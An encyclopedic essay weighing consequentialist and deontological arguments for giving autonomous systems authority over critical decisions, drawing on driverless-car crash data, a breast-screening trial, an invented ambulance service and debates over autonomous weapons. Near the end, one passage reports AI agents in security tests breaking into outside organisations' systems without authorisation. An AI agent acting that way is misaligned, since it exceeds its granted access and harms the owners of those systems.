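# Deontological and consequentialist arguments about giving autonomous systems authority over critical decisions

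## What it means to give a machine authority, and how the two kinds of theory judge it

The ethics of delegating decisions to autonomous systems is a branch of applied ethics. It concerns whether and how far people may let a machine decide matters on which someone's life, liberty or health depends. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University whose talk appears in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, listed criminal sentencing, hiring, bank lending and medical diagnosis among the fields that already use artificial intelligence. Philosophers who judge such uses mostly draw on two families of moral theory. Consequentialists look only at how good the outcomes are. Deontologists hold that people also have duties and rights, which a better outcome does not automatically cancel. Both families supply arguments for and against delegation.

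### Four degrees of machine authority

Delegation means letting a machine's output determine, wholly or partly, what happens where a person would otherwise decide. A decision is critical if an error could cause someone to lose their life, liberty, health or livelihood. Setting a prison sentence and choosing which patient gets the last intensive-care bed are critical decisions, but recommending a film is not. Saying that a machine "decides" is shorthand, because its output has authority only because some person or institution arranged for it to take effect. Anyone applying a moral theory therefore has to judge that arrangement.

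Delegation is narrower than automation. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, told the same meeting as Lin that automation covers any device that partly or fully takes over a function that a human operator performed or could perform. He noted that this definition includes the unmanned balloons with which Austria bombed Venice in 1849. But the Austrians delegated no decision to the balloons, because nothing on board selected one target over another. A program that ranks patients for a hospital bed has been delegated a decision, because it makes a choice that a person would otherwise have made.

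Authority can pass to a machine in steps. Four arrangements mark them:

- Human decides. A person weighs the case and settles it. Software may supply facts but proposes no decision.
- Human reviews every machine decision. The machine produces a decision, and nothing happens until a person approves or changes it.
- Machine decides with a human on request. The output takes effect by itself, and a person takes over the case when someone asks.
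- Machine decides alone. No person has a part in the individual case, although people still design the system, check its record and can switch it off.

Drone operators work with a similar scale, which Ito also described. Under direct control, the operator steers the vehicle. Under management by consent, the system notifies the operator of its decision and waits for approval, which is the same as human review. Under management by exemption, the system starts to carry out its decision while the operator can still override it. This is close to having a human on request, except that an operator who watches can stop an error nobody else has noticed, while a human on request helps only those affected people who know that something has gone wrong and say so.

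A human reviewer may keep less authority over a machine's decisions than the organisation chart suggests. Ito remarked that anyone who overrides a machine and turns out to be wrong has taken a huge risk, and a reviewer who feels that risk will tend to approve the machine's decision.

The steps also leave out some possibilities. *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) describes a "guardian angel" system that supervises a human's actions, whereas an autopilot is supervised by a human. The human still decides if the system can only warn, but if it can block the human's actions, the decision is partly delegated to it, even though the human acts first. The paper also describes smart highways, where the road infrastructure controls the vehicles so that moral dilemmas never arise. Where feasible, this may be better than any way of dividing the decision between human and machine, but an emergency room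 cannot prevent the emergencies it has to treat.

### Consequentialism: judging acts and judging rules

Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act or rule depends only on how good its outcomes are. The model case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, is utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. A classic utilitarian adds up everyone's pleasure and subtracts everyone's pain, weighting each person equally, and calls an act right if no available alternative has a higher total. Other consequentialists count more than pleasure and pain. Some count rights violations as bad outcomes, but they are still consequentialists because they would accept one violation to prevent two equally serious ones.

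Consequentialists disagree about whether to judge individual actions or types of action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* illustrates the difference with John Wilkes Booth's assassination of Abraham Lincoln, an individual action, and killing, a type of action. For example, a man might promise to help his neighbour move house, then find on the day that staying at home would produce slightly more happiness overall, even counting his neighbour's annoyance. An act-consequentialist would compare the two acts and conclude that he ought to stay at home, because on this view an act is wrong if and only if it "results in less good" than some available alternative would have (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule Consequentialism*, 2003). A rule-consequentialist would ask which rules would have the best consequences if people accepted them. "Don't break your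 promises" is surely one of those rules, so the man ought to go.

The second way of judging is hard to avoid when a decision is delegated to a machine. Lin compared artificial intelligence to a bureaucracy or a policy, since all three define certain decisions in advance and then automate them. A hospital that installs a program to rank patients for beds settles thousands of cases before any of those patients arrive, whereas a doctor who picks a patient for a bed settles only one. A single good or bad output is therefore weak evidence of whether the hospital chose well. An act-consequentialist can agree, because installing the program is itself an act whose consequences include everything the program does.

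The hospital must choose before those consequences occur, and consequentialists disagree about whether to judge a choice by its actual or its expected consequences. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. Judged by actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly, though she is not to blame. Many find this absurd and instead use expected consequences, which are the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Someone who has yet to choose an arrangement can use only the expected version.

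Consequentialists also distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the method by which people should decide. Hardly any recommend calculating the consequences of every choice. People often lack the information they need, or the decision isn't important enough to justify getting it. They also miscalculate, especially when they are biased or hurried or the calculation is complicated. And if everyone knew that everyone else was calculating, people might stop trusting one another to keep promises or tell the truth.

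People can misjudge consequences through ignorance or miscalculation. A machine with good data might do so less, which would give a consequentialist a reason to let it make the calculations that people make badly. But accurate calculation does not remove the worry about trust. Patients may fear a hospital that they expect to abandon them whenever doing so would produce slightly more good overall. John Harsanyi argued that trust would break down among people who decided by calculating consequences, while Peter Singer argued that it would not.

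### Deontology: constraints, rights, special duties and permissions

Deontological theories hold that duties and rights require some acts and forbid others, even when another act would have better outcomes. The usual illustration is Transplant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses at length. A surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs, and one healthy patient whose organs would save them all. If she kills him and nobody finds out, five people live and one dies. If only the number of lives matters, she should kill him. Almost everyone thinks that she must not, and deontologists accept that judgement.

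The surgeon is under what philosophers call a constraint. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) uses the word for a moral restriction that may require a person not to bring about the most good, and that does not come from any special relationship. We can also describe the case in terms of the healthy patient's right not to have his body used for other people's benefit without his consent. This right explains why people judge a similar case differently. Most think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from a track with five workers to a track with one. The one worker dies, but nobody uses him, since the five would have been just as safe had his track been empty.

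Constraints and rights protect everybody. McNaughton and Rawling observe that common-sense morality also contains special obligations and permissions. A deontologist can include both. A special obligation binds a person because of a relationship or a role. For example, a parent must care for her own child in ways she need not care for every child. A permission lets a person do less than the most good, so someone may spend his savings on his own plans even if strangers would gain more from the money.

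Judges, doctors and emergency dispatchers have duties to particular people because of their roles, and whoever transfers their decisions to a machine has to ask what becomes of those duties. Delegation also raises a separate problem about permissions. A driver may put her own life ahead of the lives of strangers, at least within limits, but it does not follow that a manufacturer may program her car to do the same, still less that a state which owes equal regard to everyone on the road may require it.

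Deontology also explains a kind of complaint that consequentialism has trouble explaining. Someone who is owed a duty has standing to object when others breach it. If a man dies after a machine ranks him low, his mother may accept that the machine saves lives overall and still ask whether the hospital wronged her son.

### Reasons that others can outweigh, and objections that good performance cannot remove

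Deontologists disagree about how firm constraints are. In traditional Roman Catholic moral theology, one may never intentionally kill an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Other deontologists, called threshold deontologists, allow a constraint to be broken to avert a catastrophe. In arguments about delegation, absolute bans are rare, and most considerations on either side are pro tanto reasons, which always count but can be outweighed by other reasons.

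A pro tanto claim still counts when something more important outweighs it. Someone who misses a promised lunch because she stopped to help at a road accident did the right thing, but she still owes her friend an apology. If promise-keeping were only a rule of thumb, she would have nothing to apologize for. Likewise, if people have a pro tanto claim to a human decision-maker, an institution that rightly overrides it may still owe them something, such as an explanation or compensation.

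Objections to delegation can also be contingent or non-contingent, a distinction that is easy to confuse with how strong they are. A contingent objection would disappear if the machine performed well enough. For example, a better diagnostic program would answer the objection that the current one misses too many tumours. A non-contingent objection would remain however well the machine performed. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised one against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. They argued that even if such weapons made moral decisions as good as a human being's, the weapons could not act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, rejects the argument as unsound.

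If the objection in principle is sound, no error rate, however low, removes it. A low enough error rate could still outweigh it if the objection is only pro tanto, meaning that it counts against giving the machine authority but can be overridden. A contingent objection can also be decisive for as long as it holds. Nobody should install a program that misses tumours merely because a later version might not.

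### How each family argues on both sides

The main arguments fit in a small grid.

| | For delegation | Against delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The machine makes fewer errors, so fewer people come to harm. | The machine repeats the same error in every case of the same kind. |
| Duties | Those in charge must not expose people to a risk they could avoid. | Those in charge owe people a human decision-maker. |

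The familiar argument for giving machines authority is that they make fewer errors, but whether they do varies from machine to machine. The opposing argument from outcomes is that a machine's errors can affect more people. Lin's example is job advertising, where a man is more likely than a woman to see openings for chief executives because past hiring favoured men. A biased program harms applicants wherever employers use it, while a biased recruiter harms only the applicants who come to her. Interactions between machines can also cause errors. Lin said that financial trading robots working against each other can crash the stock market for milliseconds at a time, and that two pricing programs at Amazon once drove the price of a textbook up to millions of dollars. These examples show how errors spread, but they don't give an error rate, so they can't establish that the errors outweigh the gains.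 Corrections also spread just as widely, provided that somebody notices the fault.

Arguments from duty can also support delegation. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, noted that earlier defenders of autonomous weapons had argued from consequences. They instead defended the weapons on the assumptions of just war theory, which concerns when war and killing in war are permissible and does not settle what is right by summing benefits and harms across people. They concluded that using the weapons is permissible, which is weaker than a duty to use them. Strawser came closer to a duty with a principle against exposing people to unnecessary risk. But he treated this principle as pro tanto, meaning that strong enough reasons can override it. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) reports that he thought the principled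 objections to autonomous weapons were strong enough to do so. A claim to a human decision-maker may be pro tanto in the same way.

### An invented ambulance service

Imagine an ambulance-dispatch service that handles 100,000 serious calls a year. It must decide how urgent each call is and which ambulance to send, often while another caller is waiting for the same vehicle. These decisions are critical because a patient ranked too low may die before help arrives. In this example, a preventable death is one that a better dispatch decision would have averted.

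The service can choose any of the four arrangements. It can leave the decision to human dispatchers. It can have software rank each call and choose an ambulance, but require a dispatcher to approve the choice before the vehicle moves. It can let the software send ambulances directly, but allow any caller to ask for a dispatcher, who can change the decision. Or it can let the software send them with no dispatcher involved. The service and all its figures are invented.

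| Arrangement | Preventable deaths a year (invented) |
|---|---|
| Human decides | 60 |
| Human reviews every machine decision | 50 |
| Machine decides with a human on request | 43 |
| Machine decides alone | 40 |

The example is designed so that deaths fall with each step towards machine authority. If the software did worse than the dispatchers, a consequentialist and a deontologist could both reject it and would have little to argue about.

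## Estimating what delegation does to people's welfare

The ambulance example stipulates how many patients die under each arrangement. A real service would have to estimate those numbers before choosing. It would set a level of human performance to compare the machine with, then multiply the number of decisions by the error rate and the average harm per error. It would add what people lose while waiting for a better system and the effects that an accuracy figure leaves out. Driverless cars are the best case for practising this estimate because one operator, Waymo, publishes both its crashes and its mileage.

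### Number of decisions, error rate and severity

For any arrangement, the harm in a year is

number of decisions × errors per decision × average harm per error.

Suppose the ambulance dispatchers misjudge 3% of their 100,000 calls a year, and one error in 50 causes a death. That makes 3,000 errors and 60 deaths. Suppose the software misjudges 4% of calls, but mostly the less dangerous ones, so that only one error in 100 causes a death. That makes 4,000 errors and 40 deaths. Keeping the dispatchers because they are more accurate would therefore lead to 20 more deaths a year.

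The formula needs a single unit of harm, but most critical decisions cause several kinds. A late ambulance can leave someone dead, disabled or frightened. An analyst can convert these into one unit, such as years of healthy life, but the conversion rates are moral judgements that readers may reject. Publishing separate counts is safer, with conversion only if one arrangement causes fewer deaths but more of another harm.

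Delegation can also change the number of decisions, usually by making them cheaper. If a machine halves the harm per decision but the number of decisions triples, total harm rises by half.

### Which people to compare the machine with

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of everyone who drives in the areas where it operates, including drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It calls this a comparison with the status quo. In some other research it uses a tougher standard, an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

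The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, has independently checked Waymo's record. In the institute's preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accept comparisons with both average drivers and the ideal driver as legitimate. The first measures the cars against how people actually drive, and the second against how well a person could drive. They add that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

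To estimate the effect on welfare, a driverless car should be compared with whoever would have driven the trip without it. The average driver is a better approximation than the ideal driver, who would rarely have been at the wheel. But comparison with the average driver overstates the benefit if the passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional, and understates it if he would have driven home drunk. Waymo says that no public data exist on the crash rates of taxis or human ride-hailing across a wide range of outcomes, so nobody can yet correct for this. An ambulance service is better placed to make the comparison because it can look up how its own dispatchers perform, including when they are short-staffed at four in the morning.

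Analysts must also count the same kinds of crashes for driverless cars and human drivers. Until 2025, American companies running driverless cars had to report even trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. But when people drive, about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A raw comparison would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are. To correct for this, Waymo focuses on crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and scales up the human injury rate to allow for unreported cases. The IIHS researchers instead discarded the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

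### What Waymo's crash record implies

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer crashes. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones.

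| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The most striking percentage in the table depends on only three crashes. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if we take the 58 as given, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large benefit. The count may also rise, because Waymo includes a crash in this category only if the police recorded a serious or fatal injury, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to about 90%.

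The benefit also varies with the kind of crash. At intersections, average drivers would have had 404 injury collisions with other vehicles, and Waymo's cars had 15. For front-to-rear collisions, the figures are 169 and 88. Those 88 are almost half of all the injury crashes Waymo's cars had.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Waymo used the method to examine 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports to the federal regulator and built the human baseline from state records of mileage and police-reported crashes, matched by vehicle type, road type and location. They sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes overall on all three measures: any injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious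 injury or worse. The largest total reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human baseline, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%.

The team found no statistically significant increase in any of the eleven crash types. This is weak reassurance for the rarer types, because a handful of crashes is too few to detect a moderate increase. Waymo also employs the researchers, supplied the mileage, and benefits from a good result. But the crash reports are public, and Waymo releases enough data for others to repeat the calculation.

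### An independent count, and a different baseline

Teoh and colleagues used the same federal reports, but read the written account of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes on public roads, involving several companies, 159 met or might have met that standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these while driving without a human, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, or 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

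The researchers admit that judging crashes from short company narratives is subjective. They tried to err against the cars by counting every "maybe" as a crash that a person would have reported. They found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, based on 14 crashes. In seven more, the severity of any injury was unknown. Counting all seven as injury crashes, without changing the figure for human drivers, still gives a reduction of about 72%.

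IIHS and Waymo report similar percentage reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%, but use very different estimates of how often human drivers crash. Waymo's baseline is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.49. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. The estimates differ partly because Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while the IIHS researchers used the average for the whole urbanised area. The periods and cities also differ.

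Waymo's figures imply 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles. The rates from the IIHS study imply about 330 over the same distance, even though the two sources agree on the percentage reduction. Both totals are crude, but a city weighing the injuries prevented against the money, jobs or road space lost to driverless cars needs the number of injuries, and that number could be wrong by a factor of two or three even when the percentage is right.

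Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A car driven by a person always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how much this matters across all the companies that file reports. Among crashes above a minimum severity, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles but only 28% of those involving driverless ones. Excluding the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so they account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may take different routes at different times from cars driving to their next pickup.

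An empty car has no occupants to injure. I don't think a consequentialist can object in principle to counting that as a safety benefit, because avoiding an injury is a real gain.

The gain shrinks, though, if the cars drive empty miles that nobody would otherwise have driven, and Teoh and colleagues warn that extra traffic could even reverse it. Injury crashes fell by 82% per mile, so driverless cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before those crashes increased. Crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%, which is a useful check because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

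### Where the record stops

These results cover a limited range of roads. Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. Quartz, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The results also pool many versions of the software, so the current version could perform better or worse than the average.

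The record also doesn't show whether the cars prevent deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six over the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars had three, chance could easily explain the difference. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to show a statistically significant effect on fatalities. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran these simulations itself, and they can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

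Waymo's record is weak evidence about other companies. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met or might have met the IIHS test, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about machines that decide entirely alone, because a Waymo car can request information from a remote human agent in a confusing situation. In the ambulance example, it is the caller who asks for a human.

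### What waiting costs

People often respond to an imperfect machine by asking to wait for a better one. Waiting does harm if the machine is already better than the people it would replace. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to calculate that harm for driverless cars. They modelled road deaths in 500 possible futures, varying how safe driverless cars were at the start, how fast they improved, how quickly people adopted them, and how safe ordinary cars became.

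RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of 500 possible futures for driverless cars. In one, consumers can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People trust them sooner, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070, about half a million fewer. In all 500 futures, early introduction saves more lives over the long term.

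The result depends on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assumed that the software improves with miles driven on the road, so a ban slows the progress that regulators are waiting for. If developers could improve the cars just as fast in simulation, waiting would do less harm, but people whom the imperfect cars would have saved would still die in the meantime. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband had co-founded a driverless-vehicle company and says that this had no influence on the report.

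Neither scenario has happened. In 2020 Waymo's cars drove only about 74,000 miles without a driver, and consumers could not buy them. Kalra thought the best time to start was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Her main reservation, that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, has held up well. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that helped to end driverless programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

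The harm from waiting is easier to estimate once a system is in use. Waymo (2026) calculates that its fleet, which drives more than four million miles a week, prevents one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days. By that estimate, taking the fleet off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes.

Waiting can still be the better choice when an early purchase locks in an inferior system. Suppose the ambulance service could install today's software, with 40 preventable deaths a year, or keep its dispatchers for two years and then install a version with 30. If today's contract fixes the software for ten years, buying now means 400 deaths over the decade. Waiting means 120 deaths in the first two years and 240 in the next eight, or 360 in total. But if the service can update to the better version after two years, it should buy now, because the total falls to 320.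 Someone who proposes to wait should therefore explain what the delay would make possible.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Driverless cars and human drivers are never assigned to trips at random, which makes it hard to choose a baseline for comparing them. Medical researchers can assign patients at random. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women having mammograms to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each scan for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

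Hernström and colleagues reported the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Radiologists using the software found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in the software group and 1.4% in the control group.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, since some tumours would never have harmed anyone. A more informative measure is the number of cancers found between screenings, because screening missed many of them. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, so the trial supports the claim that the software did no worse while saving a great deal of radiologists' time. If those radiologists then see other patients sooner, the estimate should include that benefit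 too.

The trial tested a limited form of delegation, in which the software decided how many people looked at a scan but at least one radiologist always did. Letting the software clear low-risk scans by itself would require another trial.

### Effects that an accuracy figure leaves out

The outcome-based case against delegation rests mainly on harms that a comparison of error rates leaves out. Analysts can roughly estimate some of these harms, but for others they can at best put an upper limit on the severity.

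A fault in the dispatch software, like the bias in job advertising, would affect every case of the same kind. The expected deaths per year are the yearly chance of such a fault multiplied by the deaths it would cause before anyone fixed it. If a fault would kill 100 people, a 20% yearly chance of one would cancel out the 20 lives that the ambulance software saves each year. Even ten years without a fault would not rule out that risk, because such a record is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about three faults every ten years. It is more practical to limit the deaths per fault, for example by trying each new version on a tenth of calls and comparing the results daily.

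Delegating a task may erode people's skill at it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from before and after four Polish centres introduced software for spotting growths. They included only colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no random assignment, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

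Suppose ambulance dispatchers lost skill on a similar scale, and preventable deaths under human dispatch rose by a fifth, from 60 a year to 72. If the software failed for five days a year, the lost skill would cause about one extra death every six years. If the service had to withdraw the software for a whole year, it would cause 12. The service could keep its dispatchers in practice by giving them a tenth of all calls, but since they do worse than the software, that would cause two extra deaths a year. Even if the practice preserved their skill completely, it would prevent more deaths than it caused only if the chance of a year-long withdrawal were above about 15% a year. Practising on simulated calls would cause far fewer deaths.

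A system's objective may omit outcomes that matter. Software that minimises deaths may leave an old woman with a broken hip on her kitchen floor for hours, because she is in agony but unlikely to die. Her suffering will not appear in the death count, but the service can estimate such harm by measuring outcomes that the software does not optimise. If 5,000 such callers each waited two hours longer, the service would be saving 20 lives in exchange for 10,000 hours of severe pain. Many people would accept that exchange, but somebody should have to make it knowingly. Waymo's figures have a similar gap. They leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour contributed to them. The human baseline leaves out such crashes too, so the omission distorts the comparison only if the cars cause them more or less often than people do.

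A government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may fight more often. If a machine halves the deaths per operation, the gain disappears once the number of operations doubles. Nobody can predict the number of operations well, but an analyst can calculate the break-even point and use past changes in the risk to soldiers to judge whether an increase that large is plausible.

A ruler who wants thousands of people arrested needs thousands of officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A machine that makes the decisions removes that obstacle. The probability of such abuse is so uncertain, and the harm potentially so large, that any estimate of expected harm just reflects the analyst's guess. It makes more sense to limit what any one person could do with the system. That depends on how many people must agree before its rules change, who else can see the change, and how quickly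 a court or legislature could reverse it.

The calculation so far assumes that the machine makes only the decisions people have given it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents undergoing security tests had broken into outside organisations' systems without authorisation. Those agents were general-purpose systems with broad access to computers, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often a program that only ranks emergency calls would exceed its authority. But they do show that an analyst can't assume a machine will stay within its authority. A reasonable upper bound on the harm is what the system could do with every permission it holds, and removing permissions it doesn't need lowers that bound.

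### Who lives and who dies in the ambulance example

Without those allowances, 60 patients a year die preventable deaths when dispatchers decide, and 40 when the software decides alone. The software prevents 20 deaths without harming anyone only if all 40 would also have died under the dispatchers. If only 28 people would die under either system, the software saves 32 people, but 12 others die who would have lived under the dispatchers.

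| | Die if the software decides | Live if the software decides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die if dispatchers decide | 28 | 32 | 60 |
| Live if dispatchers decide | 12 | everyone else | |
| Total | 40 | | |

The software then saves 32 people who would have died under the dispatchers, but 12 people die whom the dispatchers would have saved, for a net gain of 20 lives.

A service could not find the 28 in its records, because each patient goes through only one system. Even a perfect randomised trial would reveal only the totals of 60 and 40. Those totals are compatible with any overlap from 0 to 40, so the software might save 20 people and lose none, or save 60 and lose 40. The service could narrow this range by running the software alongside its dispatchers, without acting on its output, and examining the calls on which they disagree.

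The net gain is 20 lives in every case, so a consequentialist who counts every life equally would disregard the overlap, even though it matters greatly to the 12 people who would have lived if a dispatcher had taken their call.

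## Duties that speak for a human decision

Suppose the ambulance service's estimates are correct and the software would prevent 20 deaths a year. A deontologist can accept every figure and still think the service owes its patients a human dispatcher. Philosophers have offered three main grounds for such a duty: a machine can't act for moral reasons, its decisions don't show respect for the people they affect, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm it causes. These objections don't depend on how well the software performs. But philosophers developed most of them to oppose autonomous weapons, and they may fail against software in a hospital or a court even if they succeed in that case.

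### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser published their objection to autonomous weapons in 2015. They thought earlier critics had made two mistakes. The critics complained about defects that engineers might fix, such as poor targeting, and their complaints applied just as well to driverless cars, which few people wanted to ban. The three philosophers looked for an objection that would outlast any improvement and would apply to weapons in particular. Their argument has roughly this form:

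1. Whoever decides whether to kill someone should exercise moral judgment and act for moral reasons.
2. A machine can do neither.
3. Therefore there is a moral reason not to let a machine decide, however accurate it is.

*Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) reconstructs the argument that machines lack moral judgment. The argument is that a robot follows the instructions people program into it, so it could exercise moral judgment only if someone could write that judgment out as a complete set of principles. Many moral philosophers think this is impossible. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct is, it will seem wrong to apply it mechanically in some cases.

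An ambulance service might adopt the rule that a patient who has stopped breathing always comes first. The rule fails when a woman rings to say that her mother, who is dying of cancer and has refused resuscitation, has just stopped breathing. The service can add an exception for refusals, but then someone has to judge whether the mother meant her refusal to cover this situation. Even Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist, holds that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and judgment as well as attention to detail.

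Purves, Jenkins and Strawser leave open what moral judgment requires. It might require the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on particular cases until they fit together (reflective equilibrium). It might instead require the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or moral experiences that feel a certain way. They think it doesn't matter which is correct, because no machine could have any of them.

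The obvious objection is that programmers no longer have to write the principles. A system can learn patterns from examples, and its designers may be unable to state them. Philosophical Disquisitions raised this in 2015, along with the possibility of copying a human brain in silicon, and warned against claims about what a machine could never do. McDowell was talking about principles that a person could state and apply, so his argument doesn't show that no computation could produce the same judgments. Phones recognise faces, for example, though nobody can state the rules by which people recognise a friend's face. The same distinction answers the possible reply that a trained system is still a long list of numbers and operations, and so can't have moral judgment if moral judgment can't be codified.

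The argument depends mostly on the claim about moral reasons. A soldier with sound moral judgment might be slow and pick the wrong target 20% of the time, while a weapon with no grasp of morality might pick the wrong one 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a weapon could do better than a soldier in this way, because it might make fewer factual mistakes and carry out its decisions more precisely, but they think something would still be wrong with it.

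Some philosophers imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only people whom the rules of war allow him to kill, but who never sees the fact that he is ending a life as a reason against doing anything. Most people would feel uneasy about sending him to fight, and an autonomous weapon resembles him because it can't treat a moral fact as a reason either. Some sociopaths do get into armies because recruiters can't always detect them. But failing to keep a few out is different from adopting a policy of deploying large numbers of them, which these philosophers think is close to what a country does when it fields autonomous weapons.

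The unease about the sociopathic soldier might have another source, though. The example stipulates that he always obeys the rules, but people find it hard to set aside what they know about sociopaths. In real life, a man who sees nothing wrong with killing is dangerous because he may stop following the rules when nobody is watching. If that is what troubles people, the objection is contingent after all, and a weapon's long record of reliable operation would answer it.

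Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also appeal to the requirement of right intention, which just war theorists trace to Augustine. Critics object that soldiers act for the state, so their private intentions don't matter. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer that a police officer acts for the state too, and people still judge what she does partly by her intentions.

This answer can be compared with the intentions soldiers actually have. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for right ones. If only reasons for acting count, soldiers are preferable only when we imagine them as ideal. That conclusion depends on how much worse it is to kill out of hatred than for no moral reason. If nine soldiers in ten act from duty and the tenth kills out of hatred, someone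 who thinks this only slightly worse than killing for no moral reason would still prefer the soldiers.

### Landmines, and how much the objection weighs

Landmines are a difficult case for the argument that machines should not choose whom to kill, since they would choose without moral reasons. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a mine with sensors might tell a soldier from a child and spare the child. The argument seems to favour the ordinary mine, even though it kills children, because only the mine with sensors would be choosing whom to kill.

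Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept part of this. They say there is a serious moral objection to the discriminating mine that doesn't apply to the ordinary one. But the objection is pro tanto, and we have to weigh it against the improvement the discriminating mine would offer over ordinary mines, which kill civilians indiscriminately.

They say the same about autonomous weapons in general. If such weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, using them could be right overall. But they don't specify how much better the weapon has to be, so the argument gives little guidance when a machine is only somewhat better than the people it would replace.

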